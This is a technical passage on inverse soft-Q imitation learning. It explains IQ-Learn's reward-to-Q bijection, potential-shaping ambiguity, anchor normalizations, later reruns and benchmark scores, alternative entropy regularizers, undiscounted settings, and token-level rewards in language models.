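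Until the actor π matches π_Q, V^π(s) is too low by the divergence from π to π_Q. More training may not close this gap. Suppose π_Q has two equally high, narrow peaks, one for steering left around an obstacle and one for steering right, and the actor is a single normal distribution. The closest fit covers only one peak, which leaves a divergence of log 2, or 0.69. At γ = 0.99, this adds 0.69 to the implied reward of every action that is certain to lead to this state.

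Sampling actions can also reintroduce the variance bias, even with deterministic transitions. V^π(s') is an average over actions, but a single sampled action a' gives the estimate Q(s',a') − log π(a'|s'). For two actions with Q-values 1 and 2 and a uniform actor, the estimate is either 1.69 or 2.69. Its variance of 0.25 adds about 0.20 to the expected squared reward at γ = 0.9. If π is the softmax policy π_Q, every action gives exactly V(s'), so this part of the bias disappears as the actor approaches π_Q.

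The argument that this procedure converges makes several assumptions:

- States and actions are finite, every policy is available to the actor, and the program knows all expectations exactly.
- The regularizer is strongly convex, so that the saddle point is unique.
- Each actor update improves V^π in every state. An exact minimization of the divergence to π_Q does this, but a gradient step on a shared network can improve some states and worsen others.
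- φ is non-decreasing, or the policy and Q stay where it is still rising. Without this, the actor's step doesn't necessarily lower J.

Garg and colleagues then conclude that the procedure converges "with sufficient steps", without giving step sizes or a rate. Their robot experiments used neural networks, continuous actions and the plain χ² formula, so the argument doesn't cover them. The argument also relies on the actor staying close to π_Q, which would suggest updating the actor quickly, but in complex environments they found an actor learning rate of 0.00003, a tenth of the rate for Q, worked well and remained stable.

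### The 2021 benchmark scores

Garg and colleagues tested the online version on robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They gave each method one demonstration and let it interact with the simulator during training.

| Task | GAIL | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,080 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
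| Ant | 2,299 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

IQ-Learn reached more than 92% of the expert's score on every task. Its lead was largest on Humanoid, where it scored 5,288 with ten demonstrations, compared with 2,057 for behavioural cloning. These scores are averages over an unspecified number of seeds, without error ranges. The algorithm also included target networks and the penalty on the learner's data, so the results don't show how much the change of variables contributed.

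On Atari video games, where actions are discrete and no actor is necessary, they used 20 demonstrations:

| Game | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19 | 21 |
| Breakout | 320 | 376 |
| Space Invaders | 807 | 823 |
| BeamRider | 3,025 | 4,295 |
| Seaquest | 2,349 | 2,393 |
| Qbert | 12,940 | 11,496 |

The IQ-Learn paper reports that IQ-Learn obtained three to seven times SQIL's score, on a scale where random play is 0 and the expert is 1. GAIL and ValueDICE performed close to random play even after a million steps.

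### Later reruns

Later papers that reran IQ-Learn as a baseline found weaker results in some settings. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) trained it on a tenth of a demonstration that covered one life in the game. IQ-Learn scored 0 on BeamRider and 225 on Qbert, compared with 3,025 and 12,940 in 2021. On the other four games, it scored 88.5 on DemonAttack, 3,800 on BattleZone, 4,500 on Krull and 200 on StarGunner. The paper gives the extreme shortage of data as the likely cause. Its own method scored 11,453 on BeamRider, but that method also rewards exploration, which can raise a game score without imitating the expert more closely. Because the rerun used so little data, its results don't contradict the 2021 scores.

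The 2025 *RIZE* experiments are closer to the original robot setting. IQ-Learn did not repeat its near-expert 2021 Humanoid score in these experiments, even though it had 3 or 10 demonstrations instead of one. The two papers used different demonstrations and training set-ups, which could explain the difference.

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, also used IQ-Learn as a baseline on Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2D and Ant. They gave it the expert's actions, which their own method doesn't use. They criticize its Wasserstein version because the usual gradient penalty measures the distance between states by their raw coordinates, so two states on opposite sides of a wall can count as close. This objection doesn't apply to the 2021 MuJoCo and Atari scores, which came from the χ² version.

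## If the map is one-to-one, why does behaviour not determine the reward?

A reward determines behaviour through two maps. The soft Bellman equation turns the reward into a soft Q-function, and this map is one-to-one because B_r is a contraction. The softmax then turns the soft Q-function into a policy, but many Q-functions give the same policy. Demonstrations show only how often the expert takes each action in each state and which states follow. Even unlimited data therefore determine only the policy, not the Q-function or the reward.

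Suppose we add a number c(s) to every Q-value in state s. Each exp Q(s,a) in that state grows by the same factor, which cancels in the softmax, so π_Q stays the same. The value V(s) rises by c(s), and the implied reward becomes

r_Q(s,a) + c(s) − γ·E[c(s')].

Researchers call this change potential shaping, and the function c is the potential.

In the two-state example, "stay" keeps the agent in state 1 and "go" takes it to state 2, which it never leaves. Adding 5 to both Q-values in state 2 raises V(2) from 0.69 to 5.69. The softmax policy still picks "go" 73% of the time, but the reward for "go" falls from 1.38 to 2 − 0.9·5.69 = −3.12, below the −1.08 for "stay". The reward per step in state 2 rises from −0.62 to −0.12. This extra 0.5 per step is worth 5 on arrival in state 2, or 4.5 when discounted back one step to state 1, which exactly offsets the drop in the reward for "go".

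If two Q-tables have the same softmax policy π, each equals log π(a|s) plus its own V(s), so they differ only by a function of the state. Two rewards therefore lead to the same policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping. Kang attributes this result to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work on dynamic discrete choice, and to a 2021 paper by Cao and colleagues for the entropy-regularized setting. On the ten-by-ten grid with five actions, a reward consists of 500 numbers. The policy determines 400 of them, leaving one free for each of the 100 states.

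Choosing c = −V gives the reward log π(a|s). Its soft value is zero in every state, whatever the discount factor γ, so an agent with this reward would behave like the expert even if it ignored future rewards. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't determine γ either. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) treats γ as known for this reason.

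### Which predictions survive the ambiguity

Along a trajectory, the discounted shaping terms telescope to c(s_0). Every policy that starts in the same state gains the same amount, so differences in value between policies don't depend on the potential. In the two-state example, leaving at once yields 6.58 more discounted reward than staying forever, whether the reward is the original, the shifted one or log π. Van der Laan and colleagues (2026) use log π to estimate such differences with confidence intervals, without recovering the true reward. They also show that the ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of how the expert would respond if some actions became unavailable, such as when a platform removes an option.

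Predictions can fail when the transitions change. If "go" led back to state 1, both actions would have the same future, so only the immediate rewards would matter. An agent with the original reward would then choose "go" 92% of the time, and one with the shifted reward 11% of the time. The same percentages result if the transitions stay as they are but γ = 0, so that the agent ignores future rewards.

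### The regularizer chooses one reward

The log-likelihood part of J* is the same for every reward in the family, so the selection among them depends only on the regularizer. Kang calls this selection a "penalty preference", as distinct from statistical identification of the true reward. With more data, the method estimates the preferred reward more accurately, but that reward may not be the expert's.

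Under the χ² penalty, the preferred reward is the one with the smallest mean square on the expert's data. Suppose the expert in the two-state example starts in state 1 and follows the softmax policy. As α grows and the penalty weakens, the solution approaches a reward of −0.63 for "stay" and 0.02 for everything else. Its mean square is 0.015, compared with 0.56 for the original reward and 1.00 for the shifted one. Its average over the expert's data is zero, and would be zero regardless of the expert's actual average reward. Adding a constant k to every reward is potential shaping with c = k/(1−γ), so the overall level of the reward cannot be inferred from behaviour.

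Every Q-table satisfies the soft Bellman equation for the reward it implies, so computing a reward from an estimated Q-function is valid, even though that reward may not be the expert's. Kang and colleagues make a stronger objection to methods such as IQ-Learn, arguing that the estimated Q-function may not satisfy the Bellman equation and that computing a reward from it is not valid. Kang's later lecture note distinguishes between computing a reward and recovering the expert's.

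### What reward correlations show

Garg and colleagues nevertheless report that the rewards IQ-Learn recovers correlate strongly with the true ones. The Pearson coefficient, computed on total reward per episode, is 0.99 on Hopper and 0.67 on Pong.

Such totals can be perfectly correlated even when the rewards for individual steps are not. In the two-state example, consider episodes of 100 steps that start in state 1 and leave it at different times. Each additional step in state 1 lowers the undiscounted total by 0.46 under the original reward and by 0.96 under the shifted one. Both totals are linear in the time of departure, so their correlation is 1. Across the four state-action pairs, however, the two rewards have a correlation of −0.87.

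A high correlation between totals shows that the recovered reward ranks whole episodes much as the true reward does, which is useful for evaluating behaviour in the same environment. It doesn't show which steps earn the reward, or what an agent would do if the transitions changed. Episode length can also raise the correlation. Hopper's true reward includes a bonus for every step, and the episode ends when the robot falls. If the test episodes differed in length, any recovered reward with a positive average would also give longer episodes higher totals.

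A low correlation is equally hard to interpret. When rewards are summed without discounting, the shaping terms don't fully cancel. They leave (1−γ) times the sum of the potentials at the intermediate states, plus terms for the two ends of the episode. A reward that leads to exactly the right policy can therefore have a correlation well below 1, so the 0.67 on Pong doesn't by itself prove that the method learned the wrong preferences.

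*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared recovered and true rewards on the same state-action samples. Over six tasks (three mazes, a simulated kitchen, pushing a block and manipulating a pen), IQ-Learn's Pearson correlation averaged 0.53 and ranged from 0.34 in the kitchen to 0.65 in the largest maze. Its rank correlation averaged 0.64. These tasks don't include Hopper or Pong, so the results don't contradict the earlier figures. They do test individual rewards, but potential shaping also changes these correlations, so a method can score higher because it learned the expert's preferences better or because its choice of potential happens to suit the task.

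### Anchor actions and other normalizations

To determine the reward, we need one more piece of information per state. Magnac and Thesmar assume that in every state s the reward of one action, the anchor a_s, is known. Kang presents their argument in three steps:

1. The policy gives the differences between Q-values in each state, since Q(s,a) − Q(s,a_s) = log π(a|s) − log π(a_s|s).
2. Inserting Q(s,a_s) = V(s) + log π(a_s|s) into the soft Bellman equation for the anchor gives V(s) = r(s,a_s) − log π(a_s|s) + γ·E[V(s')], where s' follows the anchor action.
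3. Once V is known, Q(s,a) = V(s) + log π(a|s), and the inverse operator gives the reward of every action.

The equation in step 2 is linear and has the form of an ordinary Bellman equation for an agent that always takes the anchor action and receives an extra reward of −log π(a_s|s). It has exactly one solution because its right-hand side is a γ-contraction.

Van der Laan and colleagues (2026) generalise the anchor by fixing the average reward in each state, Σ_a ν(a|s)·r(s,a) = g(s), where ν is a chosen reference policy and g is a known function. If ν always picks one action, that action is the anchor. If ν is uniform and g is zero, the rewards in each state average to zero. A separate dataset with recorded rewards could also supply g.

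The table applies four conditions to the two-state example. Each of the four resulting rewards produces the expert's policy in the original environment. The last column gives the probability of "go" if that action instead led back to state 1.

| Extra condition | Stay | Go | State 2 | Probability of "go" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest mean square on expert data | −0.63 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 66% |
| "Stay" and one action in state 2 earn 0 | 0 | 6.58 | 0 | 99.9% |
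| "Go" and one action in state 2 earn 0 | −0.66 | 0 | 0 | 66% |
| Rewards in each state average 0 | −0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 77% |

Kang describes the anchor as a normalization that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Kang and colleagues add that one can choose both the anchor action and its reward arbitrarily. This is true if the aim is to reproduce behaviour in the original environment. But their method is partly motivated by the need to predict behaviour after the transitions change, and the table shows that such predictions depend on the anchor, so its reward has to be correct.

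Sometimes a particular value is well justified. For example, choosing nothing from a list of products plausibly earns zero. In other cases, the supposedly known reward may be what the researcher wants to learn. Kang's example of an anchor is engine replacement in Rust's model of bus maintenance, where the cost of a new engine is given in advance. The 2026 paper by van der Laan and colleagues lists that cost among the quantities econometricians estimate.

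Another approach is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. In the two-state example, this determines the reward up to a constant, with state 1 worth 0.73 less per step than state 2. Unlike an anchor, this assumption limits the behaviour that the model can explain. Both actions in state 2 lead back to the same state, so a state-only reward could not explain an expert who preferred one of them. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward as part of a classifier, relies on this assumption. According to Kang, its guarantee also requires deterministic transitions, a sufficiently connected environment and training that reaches the exact saddle point. Without the state-only assumption, AIRL's classifier recovers only log π.

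### Estimating the policy before the reward

With an anchor or another normalization, one can also proceed in two steps instead of maximizing J*. The first step is to estimate the policy by ordinary supervised learning, or to estimate the differences between Q-values. The second is to determine V and invert the Bellman equation. The methods below use variants of this procedure.

| Method | Estimated from the expert's choices | What sets the level of Q in each state | Separate transition model |
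|---|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | Q, in one optimization | Penalty on the implied reward | No |
| Hotz and Miller | Action probabilities | Anchor reward | Yes |
| van der Laan and colleagues, 2025 | Action probabilities | Known average reward | No |
| Kang and colleagues | Q, together with its level | Anchor reward | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Gradient of Q with respect to the action | Small implied rewards, zero at absorbing states | No |

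Hotz and Miller introduced their method in 1993. In the version that Kang describes, the researcher estimates the expert's action probabilities and the transition probabilities from data. The researcher then finds V(s) by simulating trajectories that start in s and always take the anchor action, and adding up the discounted values of −log π(a_s|s). The researcher doesn't have to solve a reinforcement learning problem for a candidate reward. However, the transition model is hard to estimate when the state has many dimensions, and its errors accumulate over roughly 1/(1−γ) simulated steps.

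Errors in the estimated policy also grow. With "stay" as the anchor in state 1, V(1) is −log π(stay|1)/(1−γ), so at γ = 0.9 an error in the log-probability causes an error ten times as large in V(1). If the data contain 100 choices in state 1, the log-probability is typically off by about 0.16, V(1) by 1.6, and the reward for "go", which is 6.58, by 1.7.

In 2025, van der Laan and colleagues replaced the simulation with regression. Their algorithm first trains a classifier to predict the expert's action, which gives an estimate of log π. It then estimates v(s,a), the expected value of the next state, in repeated rounds. Each round computes

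Σ_a' μ(a'|s')·(γ·v(s',a') − log π(a'|s'))

at every recorded next state s', where μ is the reference policy whose average reward is zero, and fits a new v(s,a) to these numbers by regression. After the last round, the value of each state is the same sum evaluated at s, and the reward is log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ·v(s,a). (Their theorem omits the factor γ in the last term, but their algorithm includes it.)

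This brings back a fixed-point computation, which the inverse operator avoids. The nested loop repeats that computation for every candidate reward, but here it happens only once, and each round is an ordinary regression. According to the paper, roughly log n rounds are enough for n transitions, or about nine for 10,000. The constant factor matters because the paper's bound allows 39% of the initial error to remain after nine rounds at γ = 0.9, and 91% at γ = 0.99. An error of size η in every regression can add up to η/(1−γ), and errors in log π grow by a factor of at most 1/(1−γ).

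The guarantee also depends on accurate regressions, which a poor choice of model can make impossible. Kang gives an example in which state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to itself, every reward is zero and γ = 0.99. The model always gives state 2 twice the value of state 1, and 99% of the data come from state 1. The model can represent the correct values, which are zero. But if repeated regression starts from any other value, the estimate grows by a factor of about 1.94 per round. With the same model, the estimate would converge to the correct values if the data followed the long-run distribution of the process, where every sample comes from state 2. A model that can represent the result of every update would also prevent the growth.

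### Adding an anchor to the one-step objective

The method of Kang and colleagues is the closest to IQ-Learn, because it also searches over Q directly. It adds the squared error in the Bellman equation at the anchor action to the negative log-likelihood. That error is the difference between the known anchor reward r_A(s) and the implied reward r_Q(s,a_s), so we can write the losses of the two methods side by side:

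IQ-Learn with χ²: E_ρE[−log π_Q(a|s)] + (1/(4α))·E_ρE[r_Q(s,a)²],

Kang and colleagues: E_ρE[−log π_Q(a|s)] + E_ρE[1{a = a_s}·(r_Q(s,a) − r_A(s))²].

The factor 1{a = a_s} is 1 when the expert takes the anchor action and 0 otherwise. IQ-Learn pulls the reward of every action towards zero, which competes with the likelihood. The anchor term doesn't, because for any policy, some choice of V makes the anchor's error zero. In the earlier one-state example, where the expert picks A 90% of the time, IQ-Learn's learner picks A only 83% of the time at α = 1, and the recovered rewards of A and B differ by 1.58. If B is the anchor, with a reward of 0, the learner picks A 90% of the time and the recovered reward of A is log 9 ≈ 2.20. This is the correct difference between the two rewards if the expert follows the softmax policy.

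Kang and colleagues train a second function, ζ(s,a), to predict V(s'), and subtract γ²·(V(s') − ζ(s,a))² from the squared error to remove the variance from using one recorded next state. They can then compute the reward of every action as Q(s,a) − γ·ζ(s,a), without a transition model.

Their algorithm, GLADIUS, alternates gradient steps on ζ and Q. They prove that it converges to the best solution even though the loss is generally not convex in the network's weights. The proof relies on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which a small gradient implies a nearly optimal loss. According to Kang, this condition holds for linear models whose features have full row rank on the data, and for sufficiently wide neural networks that stay close to their starting weights. Full row rank requires at least as many parameters as distinct points where the model is evaluated, so the guarantee doesn't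 cover small models. GLADIUS learns the level of Q only from steps where the expert takes the anchor action, which is about 100 of 10,000 transitions if the expert takes it 1% of the time.

Kang and colleagues report that GLADIUS matched or outperformed existing methods in simulations of Rust's bus problem, including a version with a very large state space. These tests support the estimation procedure when the anchor reward is correct, but they cannot show whether an anchor chosen for real data is correct.

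### Recovering Q from action gradients

The loop-free method of Chen and colleagues is for continuous actions, where the log-sum-exp has no simple formula. It starts from a diffusion policy, a model that learns to turn random noise into the expert's actions in many small steps. Such a model provides the gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to the action. Since log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) and V doesn't depend on the action, this is also the gradient of Q (with a uniform reference policy). The method has three stages:

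1. It fits Q to these gradients, with an additional loss that keeps the Q-value of each recorded action above those of slightly altered actions. It then fits V to Q by regression.
2. It adds an offset b(s) to Q and V, chosen to make the implied rewards small and to set Q to zero at absorbing states. It then fits V again.
3. It trains a reward network to predict Q(s,a) − γ·V(s').

The first stage leaves the same ambiguity as before. Chen and colleagues prove that perfectly matched gradients determine Q only up to a function of the state. The second stage resolves this ambiguity mainly by penalizing large squared rewards, as the χ² penalty does. It also sets the value of absorbing states to zero, which is a valid normalization if those states earn no reward. Because the second stage changes only b(s), its penalty cannot move the policy away from the expert's, unlike the penalty in J*. When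 transitions are random, however, the squared reward includes the variance of the next state's value. The main text gives no bound on the error of the final reward.

The method's rewards had an average Pearson correlation of 0.77 with the true rewards on the six tasks, compared with 0.53 for IQ-Learn's. Including the time to train the diffusion policy, it took 41% to 69% less time than the fastest competing method on each task. However, fitting V requires additional recorded data from a reference policy, such as one that acts at random.

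Removing the offset worsened performance on every task in their ablation. In the mazes and the kitchen, they measured performance by training a new policy on the recovered reward in the original environment, where an exact offset should not change the optimal policy. The decline there probably comes from practical limits, such as clipped rewards or incomplete training, which can make one reward harder to learn from than another with the same optimal policy.

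## Does the correspondence hold outside the standard setting?

The theory so far assumes that the agent's bonus for randomness is Shannon entropy, that γ is below 1, that the reward can be any table, and that there is only one agent. Replacing the entropy changes little. Each of the other three assumptions is needed for a particular step of the argument, so dropping one requires a substitute for that step.

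### Other bonuses for randomness

Shannon entropy enters the theory only through the maximization that produces log-sum-exp. Let Ω be a strongly convex function of the action probabilities in a state, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola. Suppose the agent maximizes its average reward minus the average of Ω. Shannon entropy corresponds to Ω(p) = Σ p·log p. For a general Ω, the value of a state is the convex conjugate

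Ω*(Q(s,·)) = max over p of Σ_a p(a)·Q(s,a) − Ω(p),

where p ranges over probability distributions, and the implied reward is

r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ·E[Ω*(Q(s',·))].

*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes Ω* as a smoothed maximum and notes that it never decreases when Q-values rise. Adding a constant to every Q-value in a state adds the same constant to Ω*, because probabilities sum to 1. The contraction proof used only these two properties, so each reward still has exactly one Q-table. *Regularized Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2024) states the contraction for a general bounded regularizer and credits it to Geist and colleagues (2019). *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the same unique fixed points.

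Concavity carries over as well, because Ω*, like log-sum-exp, is a maximum of affine functions. J* is therefore still concave whenever φ never decreases.

None of these steps requires strong convexity, but recovering the policy does. Strong convexity ensures that a single p attains the maximum, and this p is the gradient of Ω*, as *Convex Regularization in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) explains. For Shannon entropy, the gradient is the softmax.

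Tsallis entropy generalizes Shannon entropy with an adjustable order, and approaches it as the order approaches 1. At order 2, with the usual scaling, it is ½(1 − Σp²). The optimal policy is then the sparsemax, which subtracts a threshold from every Q-value in the state and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the results sum to 1. Actions with low Q-values therefore get zero probability, and *Generalized Munchausen Reinforcement Learning using Tsallis KL Divergence* (2023) shows that either the order or the weight of the entropy can control this truncation. At order ½, the entropy is 2(Σ√p − 1), and every action keeps a positive probability.

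In the two-state example, "stay" has Q = 1, "go" has Q = 2, both actions in state 2 have Q = 0, and γ = 0.9. The same Q-table implies these rewards:

| Bonus | Probability of "go" | Stay | Go | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsallis, order ½ | 78% | −1.24 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| Shannon | 73% | −1.08 | 1.38 | −0.62 |
| Tsallis, order 2 | 100% | −0.80 | 1.78 | −0.23 |
| None | 100% | −0.80 | 2.00 | 0 |

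With φ(x) = x, the objective becomes E_ρE[Q(s,a) − Ω*(Q(s,·))]. This is the log-likelihood only for Shannon entropy. With other choices of Ω, maximising it is still behavioural cloning, but with a different loss, because the objective reaches its upper limit, E_ρE[Ω(π_E)], when the learner's policy equals the expert's.

The recovered reward depends on the choice of entropy. Suppose that in a problem with one state, an expert picks action A 90% of the time and action B otherwise. Shannon entropy implies that A's reward is 2.20 higher than B's, while Tsallis entropy of order 2 implies a difference of 0.80. Both models reproduce the behaviour exactly, so we cannot tell from the demonstrations which is right.

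Sparse policies also change which problems have a solution. When the expert always picks A, the log-likelihood has no maximum under a softmax policy, but with order 2, Q = (0, −1) attains the maximum by giving B a probability of zero, as does any lower value for B. Behaviour then no longer determines the differences between Q-values within a state, so potential shaping is no longer the only ambiguity.

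Multiplying Ω by a weight τ and letting τ shrink to zero turns Ω* into the ordinary maximum. The contraction, the bijection and concavity still hold in this limit, but the uniqueness of the policy does not. The constants in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) show how uniqueness is lost. If no Q-value changes by more than ε, the absolute changes in the action probabilities sum to at most ε/τ for Shannon entropy and 2|A|ε/τ for Tsallis entropy of order ½. Both bounds grow without limit as τ approaches zero.

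With a hard maximum, an expert who sometimes picks A and sometimes B must have equal Q-values for both, and equal Q-values don't determine how often the expert picks each. The objective with φ(x) = x becomes the average of Q(s,a) minus the largest Q-value in state s. This is never positive and is zero when every Q-value is zero, so a reward of zero everywhere maximises the objective whatever the expert does.

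### Problems without discounting

The bijection fails at γ = 1 in a process that never ends, but it returns if every episode lasts exactly N steps. Each step t gets its own table Q_t, the value after the last step is zero, and

r_t(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) − E[V_{t+1}(s')].

At the last step, the Q-table equals the reward table. The calculation then runs backwards, and each earlier Q_t follows from r_t and the already computed V_{t+1}. Every list of N reward tables therefore determines exactly one list of Q-tables, and the proof doesn't require a contraction argument.

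This version allows a different reward at each step. On the five-action grid with 100 steps, the reward has 50,000 entries instead of 500. Requiring the same reward at every step removes the extra freedom, but the lists of Q-tables that satisfy it generally form a curved set.

If the agent can choose when to stop, some rewards have no Q-table at γ = 1. Suppose "stop" ends the episode with reward 0 and "loop" returns to the same state with reward r. The soft Bellman equation is V = log(exp(r + V) + 1), and its solution is V = −log(1 − exp r) when r is negative. When r is zero or positive, it has no solution, because the agent could collect reward and entropy forever. Every Q-table implies a negative reward for looping, so a search over Q would never reach the other rewards.

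For processes that run forever, another option is to judge a policy by its average reward per step. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) sets out Bellman operators for this undiscounted case. The soft Bellman equation becomes

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) − g + E[V(s')],

where g is the best long-run average of reward plus entropy. Q is still determined only up to a constant, and there is no discount factor to provide a contraction.

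*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) restores the contraction under an extra assumption. Mean-field games model a large population in which each agent responds to the distribution of all the others. The method fixes this distribution at the one observed in the expert population, which leaves a single-agent decision problem.

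They assume that some part of the transition probabilities is common to all state-action pairs: P(y|s,a) ≥ ξ(y) for every next state y, where the entries of ξ sum to a number strictly between 0 and 1. Subtracting the common part leaves P̃(y|s,a) = P(y|s,a) − ξ(y), whose entries sum to κ < 1 for every pair. The equation

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ_y P̃(y|s,a)·V(y)

then has exactly one solution, because its right-hand side is a κ-contraction. The missing term, Σ_y ξ(y)·V(y), is the same for all states and actions, and it equals g.

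Alkır and colleagues use this equation to compute a policy for each candidate reward, so their algorithm keeps a search over rewards. The inverse operator follows by rearranging the equation:

r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ_y P̃(y|s,a)·V(y).

Dividing P̃ by κ gives ordinary transition probabilities, so this is the implied reward of a discounted problem with discount factor κ. If the starting distribution of that problem is ξ/(1−κ), its occupancy measures are the long-run visiting frequencies of the original process. The earlier theory therefore applies in full, with the objective

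J*(Q) = E_ρE[φ(r_Q)] − Σ_y ξ(y)·V(y).

In the one-state example with rewards (1, 0), choosing ξ = 0.1 gives κ = 0.9 and V ≈ 13.13, as in the discounted version. The average g is 0.1·13.13 = 1.313, which equals log(e + 1), the maximum of expected reward plus entropy in a single step.

The assumption about ξ is strong because it requires some state that the agent can reach in one step from every state, whatever action it takes. No such state exists on a grid where actions move the agent to a neighbouring cell. Alkır and colleagues mention an alternative that measures the gap between two tables by its span, which is the gap's largest entry minus its smallest. Adding a constant to every entry of a table does not change the span. This alternative also requires conditions on the transitions.

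The paper reports that the recovered policies closely match the expert's in two simulated examples, one about the spread of malware and one about consumer choice. The method assumes the expert's long-run statistics are known, so these results don't show how it would perform with few demonstrations.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

A reward that depends only on the state requires every action in that state to have the same implied reward:

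Q(s,a) − γ·E[V(s') | s,a] = Q(s,b) − γ·E[V(s') | s,b] for all actions a and b.

Since V is a log-sum-exp, the Q-tables that satisfy this condition form a curved set. In the two-state example, setting every Q-value to −0.69 gives a reward of −0.69 everywhere. Raising the Q-values in state 1 to 4.99 for "stay" and 0.49 for "go" gives a reward of 0.49 for both actions there and leaves the reward in state 2 at −0.69. The midpoint of these two tables gives a reward in state 1 of 0.12 for "stay" but −0.10 for "go", so its reward depends on the action.

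If the transition probabilities are known, a search over state values avoids the curved set. Substituting Q(s,a) = r(s) + γ·E[V(s') | s,a] into the log-sum-exp gives

r(s) = V(s) − log Σ_a exp(γ·E[V(s') | s,a]).

Each table V gives one reward, and the usual contraction argument shows that each state-only reward comes from exactly one V. The reward is also concave in V. The objective

E_ρE[φ(r(s))] − (1−γ)·E_p0[V(s_0)]

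is therefore concave in V when φ never decreases, and it uses only the states that the expert visits. The policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(γ·E[V(s') | s,a]).

Garg and colleagues consider searching over V but object that Q remains unknown, so the policy doesn't follow directly. This is a real difficulty without a transition model, because the sum over actions requires the next state for every action, including those that the expert never took. They instead keep Q and change the objective to

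E_{s∼ρE} E_{a∼π}[φ(r_Q(s,a))] − (1−γ)·E_p0[V(s_0)],

where π is a copy of π_Q that the gradient treats as fixed.

In the standard objective, the optimal reward depends on the ratio ρ_π(s,a)/ρ_E(s,a), which contains the factor π(a|s)/π_E(a|s). Replacing the expert's actions with the learner's removes this factor and leaves only the ratio of state frequencies, so the optimal reward is the same for every action in a state. Before training reaches the solution, the implied reward can still depend on the action.

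The new objective doesn't use the expert's actions, so a learner can also train on recordings that show only states. However, computing the objective requires knowing where the learner's actions would lead from the expert's states, which the recordings don't show.

Garg and colleagues prove a guarantee for an idealized version that works in rounds. In round k, it fixes π at the current policy π_k and maximizes over Q completely. The new policy π_{k+1} is the softmax of the resulting table. This policy minimizes the f-divergence to a target distribution, minus the policy's entropy. The target takes its states from the expert and its actions from π_k. Write D(π) for the f-divergence between the state frequencies of π and those of the expert. The proof has three steps:

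1. The minimization could have kept π_k, so π_{k+1} scores at least as well against the target.
2. For π_k, the action probabilities cancel, and its divergence from the target is exactly D(π_k).
3. For π_{k+1}, Jensen's inequality shows that the divergence from the target is at least D(π_{k+1}).

Each round satisfies D(π_{k+1}) − H(π_{k+1}) ≤ D(π_k) − H(π_k), so no round makes the policy worse by this measure. The proof assumes that φ is concave, non-decreasing, and derived from an f-divergence.

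For a smooth f, the rounds cannot get stuck at a suboptimal policy, though the theorem doesn't prove that they reach the best one. D − H is convex in the occupancy measure, and at π_k it has the same slope as the function that the round minimizes. If a round leaves the policy unchanged, that policy already minimizes D − H. The guarantee doesn't cover the practical algorithm, which updates π after every gradient step instead of solving each round.

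Garg and colleagues tested the practical version without expert actions and let the learner interact with the environment. The table shows average returns and their reported spread.

| Task | 1 demonstration | 10 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 452 ± 50 | 485 ± 25 |
| LunarLander | 20 ± 102 | 220 ± 69 |
| Hopper | 2,507 ± 345 | 3,465 ± 51 |

With the expert's actions, one demonstration was enough to score 3,546 on Hopper. Leaving out the actions therefore lowered the score by about 30% with one demonstration and by very little with ten.

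### Reading rewards from a language model

In text generation, transitions are deterministic, because each action adds one token (a word or part of one) to the text so far. A language model assigns each possible token a score, called a logit, and chooses tokens by a softmax over the logits. If the logits serve as Q-values, the implied reward of a token is its logit minus γ times the log-sum-exp of the logits at the next position. One pass through the model therefore gives the rewards of all the tokens in a text.

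As usual, the policy doesn't determine these rewards uniquely. If a token's logit is 5, the log-sum-exp at the next position is 7, and γ = 1, the token's reward is 5 − 7 = −2. Adding 3 to every logit at the next position changes no probability, but it lowers this reward to −5 and raises the next token's reward by 3.

Such changes cancel over a complete answer. If the value after the final token is zero, the rewards add up to the log-probability of the answer plus the value of the prompt, so the total reward ranks answers to the same prompt by their probability. The token-level rewards that Li and colleagues attribute to supervised fine-tuning add only a way of dividing this total among the tokens, which the likelihood doesn't determine. A penalty on the squared reward, like the one Wulfmeier and colleagues use, selects one division.

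Cundy and Ermon (2023), in *SequenceMatch*, apply the inverse operator to a different problem, the accumulation of errors in generated text. Maximum-likelihood training doesn't control what a model does after it has written something unlike its training data. If each token has a 1% chance of leading away from the data, the KL divergence over 100 tokens is only about 1, but just 37% of the texts contain no such error. (The paper gives 1 − (1−ε)^n as the probability of reaching the end before an error. That is the probability of making at least one.)

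They therefore train the logits to minimize the χ²-divergence to an equal mixture of the data and the model's own text, using the penalty that *LS-IQ* analyses. As the weight on the entropy approaches zero, the objective becomes maximum likelihood with weight γ^t on step t. As in the robot experiments, the penalty also covers samples from the model, so the softmax is not the exact solution of the inner problem.

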